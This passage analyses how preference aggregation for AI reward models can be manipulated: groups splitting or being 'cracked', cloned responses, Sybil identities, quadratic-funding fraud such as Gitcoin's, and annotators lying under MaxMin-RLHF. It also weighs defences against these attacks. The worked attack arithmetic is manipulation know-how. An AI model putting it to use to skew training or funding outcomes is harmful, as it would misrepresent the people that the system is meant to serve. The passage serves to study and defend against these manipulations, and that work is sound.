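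In the running example, people of type a prefer policy X. At $p = -1$, X wins only if type a's total weight is more than twice type b's plus four times type c's. The table shows what happens as type a registers as more groups.

| Groups formed by type a | X, equal weights | Y, equal weights | X, square-root | Y, square-root | X, size | Y, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
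| 6 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 5.38 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| 7 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 5.29 | 5.41 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.48 | 5.00 | 5.45 |

With equal weights, X ties if type a splits into six groups and wins if it splits into seven. With square-root weights, type a must split into ten groups for X to win. With size weights, no number is enough, because splitting a group and dividing its weight among the parts leaves a power mean unchanged, as Cousins's weighted decomposability axiom requires. In this example, X also loses whenever β is above about 0.83, even if type a registers as 60 groups of one person.

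The other types can split as well. If every group splits into single members, each person has the same weight whatever β is, and Y wins by 5.45 to 5.00. Unlimited splitting therefore turns any group-weighted scheme into one that counts people equally, and type c loses the extra weight it was meant to have. If only some groups are organised enough to split, they gain at the expense of the rest.

### Max-min

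In the max-min limit, identical copies have no effect. The lowest of 8, 4 and 2 is still 2 if type a is listed a hundred times. A new group matters only if its mean reward is lower than every existing entry. If all 100 people start in one group, X wins with a mean reward of 6.2 against 5.7 for Y. If the ten people of type c then get their own entry, the lowest mean reward is 2 under X and 3 under Y, so Y wins.

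Max-min is meant to give that protection, but someone who controls the list of groups can also take it away. Suppose the developer puts 30 people of type a in a group with all of type b, and the other 30 in a group with all of type c. The two groups average 6 and 6.5 under X, and 6 and 5.25 under Y, so X now wins by 6 to 5.25. Types b and c both prefer Y, but their low rewards under X are averaged with the high rewards of type a. American electoral mapmakers use a similar tactic, called cracking, when they spread a party's supporters over several districts so that they are outvoted in each.

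### Copies of options

A developer can also change the outcome by duplicating the options that people judge. Tideman (1987) begins *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with an election from his childhood. At 12 he was nominated for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle got 12 and Charlotte got 11. If all of Charlotte's supporters preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

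Tideman defines a set of candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the set between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether the winner comes from the set or whether a particular outsider wins. Choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda rule, which gives candidates a point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot, fails because a candidate can gain from having a clone. If 60 voters prefer J to K and 40 prefer K to J, J wins. If L then enters and everybody ranks L immediately below K, J gets 120 points and K gets 140, so K wins.

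Tideman's ranked pairs rule settles head-to-head contests in order of their margins, largest first, and skips any result that contradicts the earlier ones. It is independent of clones except in a small set of cases. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removes those exceptions with a special way of breaking ties. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose among similar drafts, is also independent of clones.

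This matters for reward models because a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. In the earlier three-option example, the pooled model ranks B above A by 0.60 to 0.57. Suppose the dataset also contains two close paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly when comparing the three versions with each other. A's average win rate becomes 0.58 and B's falls to 0.56, so A ranks first although no annotator's preferences have changed.

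Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They call a method robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores, provided the data reflect people's true win rates. This requirement is stricter than Tideman's criterion, which concerns only the winner.

They propose giving a response less weight in the loss when others resemble it. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each one by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. For example, three responses at three corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added very close to one that had 0.375, those two get 0.025 and 0.395, and the others change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.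 They prove that this method is robust, assuming that each annotator gives similar responses similar rewards.

The researchers also tested the new weights on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, answers about romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates to the data moved answers about art into first place. With the new weights, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built the example to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how common clones are in practice. To use the method, the developer must also decide which space of possible responses to measure, which is much like deciding which population the annotators represent.

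### Copies of people

A paraphrase gives the developer almost no new information, so ignoring it is reasonable. A second person with the same preferences as the first has their own claim to be served, and a rule that ignored such duplicates would treat the 60 people of type a as one. The developer therefore wants to count each real person, even when their preferences match, but to count someone who signs up several times only once.

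Computer scientists call the second case a Sybil attack. John Douceur argued in 2002 that such attacks are almost always possible unless a trusted authority vouches for participants' identities. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other names. The term comes from research on internet auctions by Makoto Yokoo and colleagues.

Size-proportional weights are not false-name-proof, because they rely on an honest count. In the running example at $p = -1$, type a could make X win by adding 41 fake people who report type a's real preferences. If rewards run from 1 to 9 and the fake people claim to get 9 under X and 1 under Y, two are enough. In the max-min limit over individuals, copies of existing people have no effect, but one fake person making those claims is enough, because the lowest reward under Y becomes 1 while the lowest under X stays at 2.

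A voting rule can guard against fake identities without checking who voters are, but it must then largely ignore the size of a majority. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) studies rules that treat all options alike, never penalize people for voting, and are false-name-proof, meaning that no one gains by voting under several names. Such a rule can pick two options at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, but if even one voter disagrees, it must toss a coin. A 99 to 1 majority then has no more influence than a tie. Any rule that responds to the number of votes gives people a reason to cast extra ones.

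### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a useful precedent because people have attacked it for money. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it as a way for a sponsor to top up private donations to projects that benefit many people. If person $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

and the sponsor pays the difference between $F$ and the donations. One donor who gives 100 dollars attracts no matching money, while 100 donors who give a dollar each attract 9,900 dollars. The purpose is to correct for free-riding, since each donor to a widely shared benefit considers only their own small part of it.

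Suppose a donor gives $c$ through $k$ accounts instead of one. The project receives

$$\Big(k\sqrt{c/k}\Big)^2 = k\,c$$

so four accounts turn a 100-dollar donation into 400 dollars. This follows from the same arithmetic as square-root weights, under which splitting into $k$ parts multiplies the total by $\sqrt{k}$. Squaring the sum turns that into $k$.

A donor can increase a project's funding by posing as several people, but splitting the project's supporters reduces it. If every donor gives one dollar, funding grows with the square of the number of donors, which corresponds to β = 2. A community that divides its donors evenly between two projects therefore gets half as much in total. Buterin and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against fragmentation.

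To limit the sponsor's costs, they also describe a version that pays a fraction $α$ of the quadratic amount plus a fraction $1 - α$ of the donations. In their example, $α = 0.1$ and one person poses as 20, giving $x$ dollars from each account. The fraudster pays $20x$ and the quadratic part returns $40x$, which could go straight to the fraudster's bank account. They conclude that fraud is profitable only with more than $1/α$ identities, or ten in this case. But that calculation omits the donation part of their formula, which returns another $18x$. When it is included, a fraudster with $k$ accounts makes a profit of $0.1 \times k(k-1)x$, so even two accounts make a small profit.

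Agreements between real people are harder to sustain than one person's use of 100 accounts, because each member can gain by cheating. In one example, 100 colluders give 1,000 dollars each, receive a million between them and share it equally, for a profit of 9,000 dollars each. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives 9,801 dollars, 801 more than the profit from cooperating. Unless the group can monitor and punish its members, the agreement will probably fail.

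### Gitcoin's defences

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has distributed millions of dollars through quadratic funding. Its guidance for organisers, *Sybil Analysis*, describes grant recipients who try to vote more than once for their own project, and donors who give small amounts to many projects, sometimes to make an automated account look human. Gitcoin also watches for people who register several grants.

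By its ninth round, Gitcoin had an algorithm that flagged suspicious accounts, with human reviewers to check its decisions. The reviewers could not check every flag, so Gitcoin mostly avoided penalties. It absorbed the cost, which it called a "fraud tax", so that no project would get less than it expected. It also began switching off matching for some accounts that reviewers judged to be fake.

Later figures suggest that detection was useful but unreliable. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4 per cent of users were fake and that the checks caught about 83 per cent of them, with a margin of error from 57 to 100 per cent. It put the fraud tax at only 0.61 per cent of the funding. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that the rate of fake accounts was 2.6 times the previous one, and the system flagged 27.9 per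 cent of users. If both reports measured the rate in the same way, about 17 per cent of users were fake in round 12, and many of the flagged accounts may have belonged to real people. But the uncertainty is wide enough that the true rate could have been as high as the flagged share.

In round 14 the system flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors, or 36 per cent. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* credits the defences with avoiding 879,000 dollars of fraud tax, but warns that the data were less reliable because there had been fewer human reviews. Much of the activity was "airdrop farming", which means creating accounts that look active in the hope of receiving free tokens from cryptocurrency projects. Those accounts distorted the matching, though their owners may not have cared which projects won.

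In a later round, Gitcoin limited each project to 10 per cent of its matching pool and used a scoring system called Passport to judge whether a donor was a unique person. It dropped donations that were under a dollar or came from accounts with failing scores. It also searched for accounts with similar donation patterns, which are evidence of fraud, although real members of a close community may well support the same projects. None of these reports compares a protected round with an unprotected one, so they don't show how much money the defences saved overall.

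### Lying about preferences

People can also gain influence under their own names by misreporting what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising total reward is strategyproof. Its example for MaxMin-RLHF has two annotators, here called Ana and Ben, and two responses.

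| | Response J | Response K |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Ana's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |

If Ana is honest, the lowest reward is 0.5 under J and 0.375 under K, so the method chooses J. If she claims that J is worth nothing to her, the lowest reward under J drops to 0 and the method chooses K, which raises her real reward from 0.5 to 0.75. If the method instead maximises total reward, one dishonest annotator can make the result almost worthless to everybody by claiming to care enormously about a feature that nobody values, because that feature accompanies a response the annotator slightly prefers.

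Preventing all such lies can sacrifice as much reward as preventing false names. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best attainable average reward. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a voting rule can be immune to lying only if it always follows one particular voter or never chooses from more than two options. A rule that always follows one annotator out of 100 could leave the other 99 with almost no reward.

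They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, takes the median for each feature, and trains the policy on a cautious version of the result. Suppose five people put the value of a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person claims 1,000 instead of 10. The researchers prove a bound on the gain from lying that roughly halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. They didn't test the method on a language model.

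The median still depends on an honest headcount. If the person at 10 adds two fake accounts that also report 10, the median of the seven values rises to 4. The limit that Kim, Zhang and colleagues place on manipulation also needs an honest headcount, because it depends on a group's share of the population. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, prove that when a rule always elects a majority's favourite, groups smaller than half the electorate can't manipulate it in ways that are obvious without knowing how others will vote. Their result also assumes a fixed list of voters.

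### Weighing the defences

Weighting groups in proportion to their size is the simplest way to remove the reward for splitting, but it also removes the extra weight that protects permanent minorities. At exponents below 1, it still leaves a reason to merge a badly served group into a well-served one, unless each group's entry is a power mean with the same exponent, as explained earlier.

Identity checks can catch fake people, but they don't stop 60 real people from registering as seven groups. Raising the price of a fake account may not deter a large attack either. In the quadratic funding example with α = 0.1, if each account donates a dollar and a convincing fake costs five, the fraud is still profitable with more than 51 accounts, unless a cap limits the payout. Checks also exclude some real people, such as those who lack official documents or would be in danger if their answers became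 known. If these people belong mostly to small communities, stricter checks reduce those communities' measured size.

Fixing the list of groups in advance stops people from splitting once they can see which policy they would gain from. It works best if the developer settles the list and the rules for joining before collecting comparisons, and requires members' consent for any later merger. Latent clusters don't offer this protection because the algorithm forms them from the answers, so a coordinated faction could answer in two different styles and hope to be counted as two clusters. A fixed list also keeps any mistakes made in drawing it up, so an overlooked community needs a way to apply.

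Discounting similar groups is a more flexible defence. Statisticians treat $k$ measurements with a correlation of ρ as worth $k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, and a developer could count groups the same way. Seven identical parts of type a would then count as one group, and Y would win again. At a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.75 groups. However many parts type a split into, they would never count as more than 1/ρ groups, so X could win only if the correlation were below one sixth.

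The discount suits groups much better than individuals. If it were applied to individuals with identical preferences, it would count all 60 people of type a as one person and all ten people of type c as another, giving the latent clusters equal weight. Attackers can also hide their connection by answering unimportant questions at random and agreeing only on the one they want to influence. In 2019, Buterin proposed a related discount for quadratic funding that reduces the matching money for pairs of donors who repeatedly support the same projects. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so a fraudster with enough accounts can still collect a little from each pair.

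### Manipulation of deployed AI systems

Gitcoin's experience shows that people will create false identities when a formula pays them to, but it concerns grants rather than AI training. Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples are mathematical constructions, not observed cases. The incentive to split groups exists only where a developer gives groups their own weights. Standard pooled training has no list of groups to change, but it gives people a reason to supply more comparisons.

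Users have tried to steer deployed systems in other ways. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it on Twitter in March 2016, after it began posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The attackers exploited the way Tay learned from and repeated what people told it, so the case shows that people will coordinate to influence a system, but not that they gained from group weights.

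Public leaderboards provide a closer parallel to cloning options. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, before releasing Llama 4. A developer who can test many versions and publish only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. LM Arena disputed parts of the paper's analysis. The parallel is also imperfect because the variants competed for a ranking rather than for influence over a model's training.

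Outsiders would struggle to detect a split group in a training dataset because they would need the list of groups, the weights and some record of who belonged to each group. A developer who published the membership records could expose annotators who had answered in confidence. An independent auditor could check the records privately, and could also recalculate the result with similar groups merged to see whether the chosen policy changes.
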